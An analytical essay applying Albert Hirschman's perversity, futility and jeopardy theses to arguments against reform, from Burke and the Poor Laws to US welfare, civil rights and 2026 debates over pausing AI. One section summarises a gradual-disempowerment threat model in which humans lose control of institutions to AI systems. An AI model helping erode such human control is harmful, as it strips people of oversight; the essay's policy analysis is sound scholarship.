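# The perversity thesis: how to judge the claim that a reform will backfire

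## What it means to say that a reform will backfire

The perversity thesis is the claim that a reform will worsen the condition its supporters want to improve. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the thesis its name and traced it through two centuries of argument against reform in a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988). People still often make the claim, usually by saying that a measure will backfire or that it is counterproductive or self-defeating. In 2026, one of its targets is the idea of slowing the development of artificial intelligence so that people keep control of it.

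In September of that year Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow their rate of advance for the sake of safety. Leavy stated the objection in his headline, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the competitive edge to China, as Qi reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei used a similar argument against a stronger measure than his own. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland, of the research group AI Futures Project, quoted that sentence in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and disagreed with it.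 Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If China raced ahead regardless, development would resume, as slowly as the competition allowed.

Amodei and Lifland both want advanced AI to be safe, and both take competition with China seriously. They disagree here about how the Chinese government would respond to a pause, which nobody has tried. A reader with no special knowledge of China still has to decide how much weight to give the objection. Hirschman's categories are a useful place to start, although he cared more about why people raise such objections than about measuring whether they were right.

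### Three objections to one policy

Before his university career, Hirschman had worked on the rebuilding of western Europe at the US Federal Reserve Board and advised Colombia's planning board. He described himself as an unreconstructed, if modest, improver of the world, so he was not a neutral observer. In the lecture, he argued that opponents of reform constantly appeal to the perverse effect and that such effects are much rarer than they claim, giving both points equal weight. He expanded the case into a book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, in 1991.

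The perversity thesis is related to two others. The futility thesis is the claim that a reform will leave the condition unchanged because it affects only the surface of society. The jeopardy thesis is the claim that a reform will damage some other valued achievement, such as liberty or growth. Hirschman's lecture uses jeopardy in a narrower, more historical sense, in which a new reform endangers an older one, as when extending the vote is said to put individual liberty at risk. The broader sense is now more common, and *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) uses it.

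Sunstein, a legal scholar, is a leading advocate of "nudges", measures that steer people while leaving them free to choose. He found that critics had raised all three objections to one of his favourites, automatic enrolment, in which an employer puts workers into a pension plan unless they opt out. The futility objection is that this does far too little for retirement saving and that compulsory saving would do much better. The jeopardy objection is that people rarely depart from a default, so a plan that is optional on paper works as a mandate and compromises their autonomy. The perversity objection, made by Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes in 2014, is that automatic enrolment in American workplace pensions has often reduced total saving.

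Some invented figures illustrate their mechanism. Suppose that 60 of 100 workers on equal pay would have joined the plan unprompted and saved 6% of their wages. Automatic enrolment raises membership to 90, but the default contribution is only 3%, and everyone stays at that rate. Membership rises by half, but total saving falls by a quarter, from 360 units to 270, where one unit is 1% of a worker's wages. If the original 60 would have saved 4% instead, the same policy would have raised the total from 240 units to 270. Workers stay at the default in both cases, so knowing that they do is not enough to tell whether the reform will backfire. We also need to know how much the original 60 would have saved without it.

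Hirschman made a related point about the minimum wage. Employers may respond to an increase by hiring less labour, which lowers workers' income. But a higher wage could also raise productivity, and with it employment, so the outcome is uncertain. The textbook reasoning shows that the perverse result is possible, which is often sufficient in a debate.

Perversity and futility are hard to assert together. If a reform is meant to raise saving, a critic who predicts that saving will fall assumes that society responds strongly, in the wrong direction, while a critic who predicts no change assumes that it hardly responds at all. One policy cannot have both effects on the same outcome, for the same people, over the same period. Hirschman thought this was why different critics generally make the two arguments.

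According to Sunstein, more recent critics such as Bubb and Pildes warn of both futility and perversity, as do the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who hold that measures aimed at individual behaviour will fail, weaken support for changes to the wider system, or both. These warnings are consistent if they describe alternative possibilities, each with some probability, or if they concern different outcomes. For example, a nudge might leave saving unchanged while the politicians who passed it lose interest in a mandate. But a critic cannot predict both results for a single outcome and then count either one as confirmation. Jeopardy does not raise this problem, since it usually grants that the reform would work.

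Among the objections to an AI pause, Johnson's is a jeopardy claim, because preserving a competitive edge is not the purpose of a moratorium. Amodei's objection that a pause is "infeasible" fits none of the three theses, because it means that a pause cannot be carried out, whereas a futility claim is that it can be carried out but will change nothing. His worry about authoritarian states is harder to classify. If a pause is meant to keep powerful AI under accountable human control, and the worry is that less accountable governments will build it first, this is a perversity claim. If a pause is meant only to prevent accidents, the same forecast is a jeopardy claim, unless those governments are also more careless. The classification depends on the goal, which people who argue about a pause often leave unstated.

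### Why critics reach for perversity

Hirschman explains that opponents of a reform often face an audience that approves of its aim, whether that is relieving poverty or widening the vote, so an open attack on the aim would lose. They therefore endorse the aim, "sincerely or otherwise", and argue that the reform will defeat it. Similarly, a politician who opposes an AI safeguard is unlikely to say that humans ought to lose control of AI, but can say that the safeguard will hasten that loss.

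The perversity argument also has a logical appeal. A jeopardy argument requires people to weigh unlike things, such as liberty against security, and they will weigh them differently. Critics who argue perversity judge a reform by the reformers' own goal. If they are right, anyone who shares that goal and has no other reason to support the reform should drop it, without weighing any trade-off. Sincere critics have as much reason to like this as insincere ones, so the argument's popularity is little evidence of whether any one person who makes it is honest.

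Conservatives are not the only people who use the perversity thesis. Hirschman noted that whoever is out of power tends to use it, and a recent case comes from people who want more regulation of AI. In October 2026 the news site *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the bill arguably made it legally harder than it already was to prevent the release of a dangerous model, which is a perversity claim in the strict sense. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that AI safety advocates said much the same and that Anthropic promised a revision. A lawyer could largely check this claim by comparing the government's powers under the draft with its existing powers. A claim about how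 China would respond to a pause can't be checked this way, because there is no text to compare. Hashim also feared that a weak bill would forestall a stronger one. That claim is also much harder to check, and it has the same form as Chater and Loewenstein's complaint about nudges.

### Backfire and the wider class of side effects

A reform backfires when its net effect is the opposite of its stated goal. Hirschman called this a perverse effect, and a perversity thesis is the claim that a reform will have one. A minimum wage that causes some workers to lose their jobs harms those workers, but if the goal was to raise the total income of the low-paid, it has backfired only if that total falls.

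An unintended consequence is any effect that the reformers did not aim for, whether welcome, harmful or neutral. Hirschman called backfire "a special and extreme case" of unintended consequence, and he also described the other kinds.

Some side effects are welcome. Adam Smith's merchants, for example, pursue their own gain and unintentionally make the whole country more prosperous. Hirschman thought people pay little attention to such effects because they pose no urgent problem. People are therefore more likely to remember bad side effects than good ones.

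Some actions have almost no side effects. Much social assistance does not tempt people to behave in ways that would qualify them for it, though welfare payments are usually criticised for doing so. Albert Hirschman observed, for example, that people are unlikely to blind themselves to claim a disability benefit.

Harmful side effects that reduce a reform's benefit without cancelling it are the closest thing to backfire. Drivers who wear seatbelts may take less care and cause some extra accidents, yet Hirschman considered it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise. A government that devalues its currency to improve the balance of payments also raises prices at home, but this seldom undoes the whole gain. Hirschman offered both judgements as descriptions of what is typical, without data. The economist Sam Peltzman, the best-known sceptic about seatbelts, claimed less than people often suppose.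 Sunstein points out that Peltzman, after whom the careless-driving effect is named, reported futility in 1975, not perversity.

Critics often combine these categories. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a patchwork of regulation "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Cost and confusion are side effects, and a law can have both and still achieve its purpose. Only "self-defeating" means that the regulation backfires, and that claim needs separate evidence.

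Hirschman had a sharper complaint about how critics of reform use the idea of unintended consequences. The idea entered social thought as a lesson that people cannot foresee everything their actions will do. Critics who assert the perverse effect start from that lesson, yet they confidently predict that a reform will produce the exact opposite of what was intended. If society is too complicated for reformers to predict, it should be too complicated for their critics as well. This argument counts against anyone whose only premise is that reforms have surprising effects, but not against a critic who has specific evidence about a specific response.

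### Gradual disempowerment and policy resistance

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace the people these depend on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea as an alternative to the more familiar scenario in which AI systems seize control suddenly. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought to function. When institutions no longer need people, people's ability to steer them also weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. This can happen without any AI system plotting it, because ordinary competition pushes firms and governments to replace people,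 and companies that grow rich in the process can use their wealth to shape policy and opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues base this argument on mechanisms, not a measured trend, and they list measuring disempowerment among the tasks still to do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If the danger is real, it weakens one of Hirschman's reasons for confidence. He thought backfires would be uncommon to the extent that governments make policy repeatedly and in small steps, which lets them notice and correct mistakes. A legislature can revisit a minimum wage every year, but the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe could become effectively irreversible, so there might be no chance to correct a remedy that made it worse.

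Policy resistance is the tendency of a system's responses to weaken or defeat an intervention. The term comes from system dynamics, the study of complex systems through computer models of their feedback loops. Kulveit and colleagues describe policy resistance without using the term. Rules that limit the influence of AI usually give up something valuable, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. A company, for example, may hand decisions to AI systems even if this violates the letter or spirit of the law. Countries that decline the rules may also grow richer than those that adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such limits will probably serve mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones. This is a much weaker claim than that the limits will backfire. Resistance can remove some, all, or more than all of a reform's benefit, and the offset ratio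 measures how much.

Three kinds of remedy for gradual disempowerment attract these objections: limits on AI development, human oversight rules and income support. Critics of limits on development say that rivals will pull ahead. Oversight rules require people to supervise or approve what AI systems do. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that human supervisors could keep up with AI labour on a large scale, an objection closer to futility than to perversity. Income support would share the proceeds of AI with people who can no longer earn a living from work. Kulveit and colleagues use the word "backfire" for this remedy, because citizens who depend on the state for their income lose some of their influence over it. One bill can combine several remedies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before the US Congress in December 2026, would let a federal body limit how fast an AI company's capabilities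 grow and also require "meaningful human oversight", as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Judging the claim that any of these measures will backfire takes three steps. The first is to specify which outcome is supposed to get worse, for whom, by when, and compared with what alternative. The second is to test the claim against evidence about how people and institutions have responded to similar measures. The third is to decide what to do, often before the evidence is complete, since nobody has yet tried some of these measures on the scale their supporters propose.

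## How the backfire argument has been used since 1790

Critics of a reform now tend to say outright that it will backfire. Earlier critics made the same claim in different words, saying that liberty would end in slavery or that relief for the poor created paupers. Hirschman's lecture is a good collection of examples, arranged around a scheme of progress that he borrowed from the English sociologist T. H. Marshall.

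In a 1949 lecture, Marshall divided citizenship into three parts, each of which took roughly a century to win. The struggle in the eighteenth century was for civil rights, such as free speech and even-handed justice. In the nineteenth, the right to vote spread to larger groups. The welfare state of the twentieth century added a social part, on the view that people need some minimum of education, health and economic security to lead a civilised life and use their other rights. Marshall was speaking under a Labour government, when the social part seemed nearly won. By 1985 it no longer did, as the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf pointed out at a meeting on welfare policy. His remarks led Hirschman to think that all three advances had met a powerful reaction, and that the one against the welfare state might be mild compared with the other two.

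Some of the three reactions were harder to define than others. Opponents of the French Revolution rejected all of it, so Hirschman could not isolate their opposition to civil rights. Few of the writers who despised democracy a century later proposed to take the vote away from anyone, so he had to piece the second reaction together from philosophy, psychology and literature. The third was still under way when he spoke in 1988. He was also looking specifically for arguments that recur in all three. His collection therefore shows what a perversity argument looks like, but not how often opponents of reform used a different argument instead.

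### The French Revolution

The reform here was the attempt to found a state on liberty and the rights of man. Edmund Burke, the British politician and writer, predicted in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that the attempt would end in "an ignoble oligarchy". He also imagined soldiers putting down civil disorder: "Massacre, torture, hanging! These are your rights of men!" The Terror began three years later. Hirschman conceded that after it, the thought that a bid for liberty can lead to tyranny "almost forced itself upon one's mind", but he was impressed that Burke had the thought so early.

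Burke's forecast was about one country. After Napoleon's fall, the German political economist Adam Müller turned it into a general law. He wrote that thirty years of French history had proved that man, acting by himself and without religion, cannot break his chains "without sinking in the process into still deeper slavery". This law covers every attempt at liberation by people without faith. Claims this broad recur in the later cases, and they deserve suspicion because a critic with good evidence about one reform doesn't need a law about all of them.

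Joseph de Maistre, another opponent of the Revolution, attributed the reversal to Divine Providence. In *Considérations sur la France* (1797), he explained why Providence had let the revolutionaries fight each other for so long. An early counter-revolution would have brought them before official courts, which would probably have punished only a few great criminals. Providence wanted many more of them to die, he argued, so she let them "fall under the blows of their own accomplices". Strictly speaking, this passage is about the fate of the revolutionaries, and reformers can come to a bad end even if their reform succeeds. Hirschman included it for its moral that people who try to improve the world radically are half foolish and half criminal, and that a higher power makes sure they achieve the opposite.

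Albert Hirschman traced the form of Burke's argument back to Adam Smith's merchants, whose self-interest unintentionally enriches their country. Burke had told Smith that he agreed entirely with his economics. He only had to swap good and evil in Smith's idea, so that people who strive for the public good bring about a calamity.

### The wider vote

During the nineteenth century, European states extended the vote to more and more people. Many educated Europeans hated this, and some said so without mentioning its consequences. The novelist Gustave Flaubert called universal suffrage "the shame of the human spirit". Such remarks are hard to reconcile with Hirschman's view that critics dare not attack a popular aim openly. Flaubert was writing in private letters, but Henrik Ibsen wrote a tirade against majority rule for the public stage, giving it to the hero of *An Enemy of the People* (1882).

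Gustave Le Bon made a perversity argument in the proper sense. His bestseller *Psychologie des foules* (1895) drew on medical research into infection and hypnosis. He held that a person alone can reason, but a crowd cannot weigh pros and cons, and a demagogue who knows a few simple rules can enslave it. He counted electorates and parliaments as crowds. He argued that a parliament will spend more and more under pressure from particular interests. It will also pass one law after another in "the illusion that equality and liberty will be better safeguarded thereby", until people who wanted to govern themselves are ruled by a bureaucracy. Le Bon regarded universal suffrage as a superstition that only time could cure, and he did not campaign to take the vote away.

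He cited the English philosopher Herbert Spencer for support. In *The Man versus the State* (1884), Spencer wrote that uninstructed legislators of the past had "continually increased human suffering in their endeavours to mitigate it". Spencer was criticizing what legislators do, whoever elects them, so his complaint applies to social legislation at least as well as to the vote.

Hirschman said that, with hindsight, one could easily hold this literature partly responsible for the collapse of democracy in Italy and Germany between the wars. If so, the second reaction had produced "history's most striking instance of the self-fulfilling prophecy". He did not try to show this, and those democracies had plenty of other troubles. But a forecast that an institution will fail can help cause the failure if enough people believe it and stop defending the institution.

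### Poor relief and the workhouse

England's Poor Laws provided for the poor out of local taxes. In May 1795, the squires of Berkshire decreed at Speenhamland that parishes should also top up low wages, according to the price of bread and the size of the family. Other parishes did the same, though historians disagree about how many.

*In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) points out that the case against relief was older than this scheme. In 1786, Joseph Townsend told a fable about goats and dogs on a Pacific island, whose numbers settled into balance with their food supply. He argued that the number of poor people would settle in the same way without relief, and that in general "it is only hunger which can spur and goad them" to work. Thomas Malthus developed the argument in his 1798 essay on population. He thought that allowances for children increased the number of poor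 people by letting couples marry before they could support a family, and that workers who did not fear hunger had no reason to please their employers or to save. In 1833, in a passage that Hirschman quotes, Edward Bulwer-Lytton wrote that the Poor Laws, "formed to relieve the distressed, have been the arch-creator of distress".

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels also thought the top-ups had impoverished farm workers, but they blamed employers. Block and Somers illustrate the mechanism with a farmer who pays eight shillings a week, to which the parish adds four. Seeing this, the farmer pays seven the next week, and the parish has to add five. In this example the farmer captures part of the subsidy, but the family is no poorer because it still receives twelve shillings. For the policy to leave workers poorer, wages would have to fall by more than the parish made up, or fall for workers who received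 no relief.

A Royal Commission reported on the system in 1834. The commissioners sent out a questionnaire, and their main evidence was hundreds of stories from parish officials, mostly clergymen, about the degradation of the rural poor. According to Block and Somers, the commissioners worked unsystematically and confirmed what they had set out to find. This doesn't settle whether the old law increased poverty, but Parliament accepted that it did and passed the New Poor Law later that year.

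The New Poor Law was based on the idea that help tempted people into poverty and so had to be made unpleasant. It made the workhouse the only form of relief. The radical writer William Cobbett objected that this meant imprisoning the poor, making them wear special clothes, separating them from their families and allowing their bodies to be dissected when they died. Benjamin Disraeli, a future prime minister, told voters in 1837 that the law announced to the world that "in England poverty is a crime". Charles Dickens attacked it in *Oliver Twist*. People demonstrated and rioted against the law, and officials never fully applied it in the industrial north.

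The reform had at least one unwanted side effect. The University of Warwick's *The impact of welfare reforms* describes research that found large increases in crime in the counties that made the deepest cuts. The cuts led to about 2,700 additional property crimes a year, 17.2% more than before the reform. Other kinds of crime did not increase, and the extra thefts came mainly in winter, when there was little farm work.

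Hirschman believed that this experience discredited the perversity argument about welfare for a long time, and suggested that this might be one reason Britain introduced its welfare state so smoothly in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. But Spencer's sweeping version dates from 1884, when the argument was supposedly discredited. Scholars also kept believing the commissioners. Block and Somers show that even the reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who criticised the inquiry as biased, accepted its central finding that the top-ups were destructive. So although the argument may have lost its political force, the commissioners' account remained respectable, and Americans later took it up.

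### The argument returns in America

When Richard Nixon was president, his adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan drew up a plan to guarantee poor families a minimum income. Martin Anderson, also on the White House staff, responded with a memo of extracts about Speenhamland from Karl Polanyi's history *The Great Transformation*. He worried that the minimum would become a maximum. Nixon asked Moynihan whether Polanyi's account was right, and Moynihan's staff consulted historians. The Senate eventually defeated the plan, though Block and Somers, who tell the story, do not claim that the memo was the reason. In December 2000, when the Canadian prime minister Jean Chrétien raised the idea of a guaranteed income, the *National Post* also warned its readers about Speenhamland.

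The sociologist Nathan Glazer made a subtler case in 1971. "Our efforts to deal with distress themselves increase distress," he wrote. Families, churches and local communities used to look after people in trouble. As they weaken, the state takes over their work, which gives people less reason to turn to them and weakens them further. (In the same year the computer modeller Jay Forrester attributed similar reversals to feedback loops, for which Hirschman mocked him.)

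Charles Murray returned to the blunter reasoning of the 1830s in *Losing Ground* (1984), an attack on American welfare policy since the 1960s. "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead," he wrote. He imagined a couple, Harold and Phyllis, for whom welfare is a better choice than a badly paid job, and who then stay on it. *From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (Faust, 2025) explains that Murray presented the failure of welfare as the result of several laws that no programme can escape. One is that any payment to people in an unfortunate condition makes being in that condition more worthwhile. This is nearly true by definition, but it does not establish whether enough people respond to outweigh the help.

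These arguments all have the same form but give different causes for the reversal. Maistre attributed it to Providence, Le Bon to the psychology of crowds, and Malthus and Murray to the incentives that poor people face in a labour market. The incentive arguments are at least easier to test, because researchers can count the people who stop working when relief becomes available, whereas nobody can check what Providence intends.

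The series is less consistent than Hirschman's lecture suggests. Glazer attributed the backfire to the decline of families and churches, which is not really a market incentive. The order is not chronological either. Hirschman said that the perversity argument was "invented" in the wake of the French Revolution, but Townsend published four years before Burke, and Hirschman's own list of Poor Law critics begins with Daniel Defoe, who died in 1731. So the incentive version is the oldest of the three, and Hirschman discussed it last because he was following Marshall's order.

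### Colombia's Law 200

Hirschman mostly did not try to find out whether the critics were right, except in one case he had studied decades earlier. In 1936, Colombia passed a land reform, Law 200, which aimed to turn tenant farmers into owners and otherwise improve rural life. According to most Colombian accounts, it did the reverse, because landowners reacted by evicting their tenants, who became landless labourers. Hirschman kept finding this story in histories, newspaper articles and political speeches, from radicals as well as conservatives, and he became suspicious because people repeated it so automatically.

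He went through the historical record for his book *Journeys toward Progress* (1963) and became certain that Law 200 had been "unjustly defamed" and had accomplished a variety of useful things. The lecture mentions this only in a footnote, which does not list the accomplishments or say how many tenants lost their land. A law can do some good and still leave tenants worse off on balance, so the footnote alone does not settle whether the law backfired. It does show that a backfire story can become common knowledge in a country even though a researcher who checks the record reaches a very different conclusion.

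At first, Hirschman attributed the story to a Latin American habit of seeing failure everywhere, which he called "fracasomania", from the Spanish word for failure. By 1988 he thought this explanation was too narrow, since people without that habit argued the same way.

### Two welfare laws, 162 years apart

In 1996, the US Congress ended poor families' entitlement to federal assistance and put time limits on their benefits. *From poverty to perversity* (Block and Somers, 2005) compared this law with the New Poor Law of 1834. The countries and periods were very different, but both laws replaced an established system of relief with one that relied on market pressure. The paper found that the perversity thesis had mobilised support for both laws by shifting the blame for poverty. According to a quotation in UC Davis' *Sociologists Say Malthus Shapes Welfare Policy Today*, Malthus had redefined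 poverty from "a problem of inadequate income" to "a problem of bad behavior".

Block and Somers call the shift a conversion narrative. The convert comes to believe that low wages and lack of work are only the surface of the problem, and that its real cause is the damage welfare does to poor people's character. In their view, this helps the thesis survive contrary data, because someone who has accepted it can dismiss figures on wages or jobs as superficial.

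In some cases the resemblance between the two debates was deliberate. Anderson, who wrote the Nixon memo, later quoted Polanyi's account of Speenhamland at length in a book against welfare. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb drew explicit parallels between the old Poor Law and American welfare. These writers knew which debate they were reviving, so Hirschman's description of people who "lumber predictably" through the same moves, as if by reflex, does not fit them.

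For *Beyond Deservingness*, Guetzkow (2010) read the transcripts of fifteen congressional hearings on poverty and welfare, and compared the years 1964 to 1968 with 1981 to 1996. In the 1960s, policymakers thought that a lack of opportunity had broken down poor urban communities and left people hopeless, so they set up job training and community programmes. By the end of the later period, they blamed the breakdown of the family, which they thought welfare encouraged by supporting births outside marriage. They therefore saw time limits on welfare as a cure, and the Republicans who backed the 1996 law presented it as compassion towards people whom welfare had trapped.

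Guetzkow also searched congressional documents from 1960 to 1997 for the word "undeserving". Hardly anyone had used it to describe the poor, and those who did were mostly supporters of welfare describing their opponents' views. This is good evidence for Hirschman's claim that critics of a reform say they share its aim, at least in public.

It is harder to say how far the argument caused the 1996 law. The Manhattan Institute, the think tank that sponsored *Losing Ground*, credits Murray with reversing national opinion within a decade. McCarthy, who reviewed a later book by Block and Somers for the Boston Review, thought they also gave ideas too much credit and business interests too little. He asked why Malthus's ideas won and not the cooperative solution to poverty that the factory owner Robert Owen offered Parliament in 1817. Comparing two laws that both passed cannot explain why one idea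 won and the other lost. The roles of ideas and business interests also overlap, because spreading an idea takes money. Faust notes that the institute sent more than 700 free copies of Murray's book to academics, journalists and officials.

### Opposition to the Civil Rights Act

Driver (2014), in *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia*, applied Hirschman's three theses to the American civil rights movement, which Hirschman did not discuss. Driver examined opposition to Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars hotels and restaurants from turning customers away because of their race, and to a similar city ordinance in Phoenix. He used speeches, testimony and newspaper articles by three prominent opponents. Some politicians made openly racist attacks on Title II, but Driver found that mainstream critics usually avoided them.

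Barry Goldwater, soon to be the Republican candidate for president, told the Senate that he was firmly against racial discrimination. His main objection was a jeopardy claim, that enforcing Title II would require a police state. He also made a perversity claim, that the law could ultimately destroy the freedom of the people it was meant to help. William Rehnquist, a future chief justice, opposed the Phoenix ordinance on grounds of jeopardy and futility. He wrote that the law could not change a proprietor's mind, so it would leave proprietor and customer "glowering at one another across the lunch counter".

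Robert Bork, then a law professor at Yale, used all three theses in one article for the *Chicago Tribune*. He warned about liberty and argued that Title II could "worsen rather than improve" relations between racial groups, because it would encourage people to organise and litigate along racial lines. He also predicted that the government could not enforce Title II in tens of thousands of businesses. These last two predictions did not contradict each other, because one was about race relations and the other about enforcement, though Driver considers it sophistry to argue perversity and futility together.

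Bork and Rehnquist had both renounced their opposition to the law by the early 1970s, at Senate hearings on their appointments. Their reversals are better evidence of how quickly opinion moved than of what the law had done, since by then, as Driver notes, no lawyer could hope for confirmation without endorsing it. Driver treats it as obvious that the warnings proved wrong and does not try to measure race relations before and after the law. He does show that respectable opponents of a reform now almost beyond criticism argued much as Hirschman would have expected.

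The second half of his article is about liberal law professors, who often say that the Supreme Court harms the causes it takes up. Their standard example is the death penalty. The Court tried to end it in 1972, when its use was already dwindling, and many states responded by passing new death penalty laws. Driver quotes one of these professors, Cass Sunstein, the defender of nudges, who wrote in 1991 that "judicial involvement may well undermine the very causes that it purports to help". These scholars are much less pessimistic than Murray or Müller, because they doubt only that courts can bring about reform and recommend going to elected legislatures instead.

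### "Unintended consequences" in American politics

American critics of reform have increasingly expressed the perversity thesis as a warning about "unintended consequences". Faust traced this phrase through social theory and searched for it in the online records of Congress. The phrase appeared fewer than a hundred times in each two-year Congress before the 1990s, but more than a thousand times in each of the two Congresses from 2007 to 2010.

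The meaning of "unintended consequences" has changed considerably. When the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about "unanticipated consequences" in 1936, he meant results that people had failed to foresee, and he stressed that these might be welcome. The economist Friedrich Hayek was thinking mainly of welcome ones, such as the unplanned order of a market. In recent debates, people usually use the phrase to introduce a confident forecast of harm from a government policy. In 2014, for instance, Senator Tim Scott called fewer entry-level jobs the "obvious impact" of a higher minimum wage and, in the same statement, an unintended consequence. Faust thinks that Murray's book did much to establish the new meaning.

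She concludes that the argument is often an expression of faith in markets that passes for an empirical prediction. Her counts cannot show this, because they are totals for a phrase that members of both parties used against almost every type of bill. Her statement that conservatives used it most consistently against progressive reforms rests on examples. She says the argument's value depends on evidence about the particular policy, and does not claim that it is always wrong.

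Faust also writes that opponents of progressive reform who use the phrase clearly mean that a policy will backfire altogether. Some of her examples fit this description. During the debate over a law against abusive credit card practices, Senator Norm Coleman warned Congress not to "inadvertently harm the very people we are trying to protect", meaning borrowers with poor credit who might lose access to loans. In other examples, critics predicted harm but not necessarily a backfire. One said that using more corn for fuel would cause food shortages in developing countries, which is a jeopardy claim, because the policy could still achieve its purpose of replacing other fuels. Another said that employers who had to offer paid sick days would cut health benefits, which would be a backfire only if workers lost more than they gained.

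The perversity thesis also has a left-wing version. Some legal scholars argue that the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which Congress passed to support unions, became a tool for disciplining them, or that court victories pacify a movement by giving it the appearance of success. These critics usually recommend grassroots activism instead of legal reform, whereas conservatives recommend the market. According to Faust, the left-wing critics seldom use the phrase "unintended consequences", so a search for it would miss most of them.

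## What the argument's long history does and does not prove

Hirschman collected two centuries of warnings that reforms would backfire, but he did not count how many came true. He told his Michigan audience that he would not dispute what Burke or Le Bon had said, or go into the substance of the case against welfare. He still concluded that reforms backfire much less often than critics say, so he had to infer the likely truth of people's claims from the way they argue.

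In a passage from his 1991 book that Sunstein quotes, Hirschman wrote that he wanted "to establish some presumption" that the standard reactionary reasoning "is frequently faulty". Evidence about a particular reform can overturn that presumption. Even this modest claim needs support, and some of Hirschman's reasons for it are stronger than others.

### From repetition to suspicion

Critics claimed that the rights of man, the vote and poor relief would each backfire. These reforms have little in common, so people who had studied each one on its merits would presumably have reached different verdicts at least some of the time. The repetition of the same claim suggests that many of the critics had reached their conclusion before they looked at the reform.

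How much confidence we should have in a warning depends on how often the critic also warns about reforms that don't backfire. Suppose 5 out of 100 reforms will backfire. A careful critic warns about those 5 and 5 others, so half of the warnings are right. A careless critic warns about the same 5 and 45 others, so one in ten is right. A third critic warns about all 100 and is right 5 times. We learn nothing from this critic's warnings, because each reform has a 5% chance of backfiring with or without them.

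But the chance that the reform will backfire has not fallen either. It would fall only if critics singled out the reforms least likely to backfire, and Hirschman did not argue that they do. So repetition can make a warning worthless without making the reform any safer. How worried to be still depends on how many of the 100 reforms backfire, which we can't learn from a history of rhetoric.

Hirschman also suggested that critics might repeat the claim, true or not, because it flatters them. It lets them think that they see where a reform will really lead while ordinary people grope in the dark. Maistre admitted to this pleasure, writing that it was "sweet" to fathom God's design in the midst of a cataclysm. Hirschman asked whether other analysts embraced the perverse effect to feel good about themselves, and Sunstein connects this with what psychologists call desirability bias, the tendency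 to believe what one would like to be true. But reformers also enjoy thinking that their plans will relieve poverty, so if flattery is a reason to discount the critics' warning, it is also a reason to discount the reformers' promise.

Hirschman's other considerations concern the reforms themselves. His examples, such as drivers who take less care when wearing seatbelts, show that a reform can have welcome side effects, hardly any, or harmful ones that leave part of the benefit intact. Backfire is one possibility among several, though a handful of examples cannot show how common it is. His more general reason for expecting few backfires was that governments can correct their mistakes when they make policy repeatedly and in small steps. This is a real reason for confidence, but it does not cover large, sudden changes such as the French Revolution. Even when policy moves gradually, somebody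 has to measure the outcome, officials have to be willing to act on bad news, and the correction comes after the harm. The argument therefore supports the view that backfires seldom last, but it is less reassuring about an untried measure.

In an article for The American Prospect, written after the Reagan and Bush years, Hirschman observed that being able to imagine a perverse reaction to a reform is very little evidence of how many people will have it. Wisconsin had begun to take child support directly out of the wages of absent parents, usually fathers, and reformers wanted a federal law to spread the practice. A memorandum then went round listing every unintended repercussion its author could think of. Unmarried men might insist on abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman thought such possibilities were worth considering in advance. But even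 if every reaction on the list is possible, the great majority of fathers may simply pay.

### When the critics are right

Earlier charges against reform had been false, or had seemed false to Hirschman, and he took this as a sign that the current ones were false or wildly exaggerated. A reviewer for the conservative magazine Chronicles rejected this inference. Hirschman had complained that the right made many silly predictions about liberal ideas, and the reviewer answered that the left "has usually managed to live down to them".

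The review does little to prove this. Its main evidence is that Harlem was still poor after decades of welfare and that much of the money went to middle-class administrators. If so, welfare did less than its supporters hoped, but that doesn't show it made people poorer. Hirschman had also argued that the perversity and futility theses are incompatible, because welfare can distort the decisions of the poor only if the money reaches them, and under the futility thesis it goes elsewhere. The reviewer doubted this, and a large programme can do some of each. But the same money can't support both objections, since money that stops with an administrator can't lead anyone to give up work.

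An argument may recur because the thing it describes recurs. Surveyors warn about damp in houses of every age and style because water gets into all of them. Maistre could say that Providence punishes human presumption in every century, and an economist could say that people always respond to incentives. On either view, we would expect to hear the same warning about quite different reforms. The repetition therefore does not show whether critics are reciting a formula or describing what they observe. We can learn that only from the record of particular cases.

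The case that opens Hirschman's series is awkward for him because Burke's forecast largely came true. Hirschman himself called Burke's foresight "uncanny". The political theorist John Dunn went further in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* (1991), writing that in the short term Burke "happened to be right" and that Hirschman had also put him in the wrong category. Dunn reads Burke as arguing mainly that rebuilding the whole French state on democratic lines would destroy liberties people already had, rather than that granting personal liberties would produce tyranny. The argument Dunn describes is a jeopardy claim, and its target is democracy, which belongs to Marshall's second stage, not his first.

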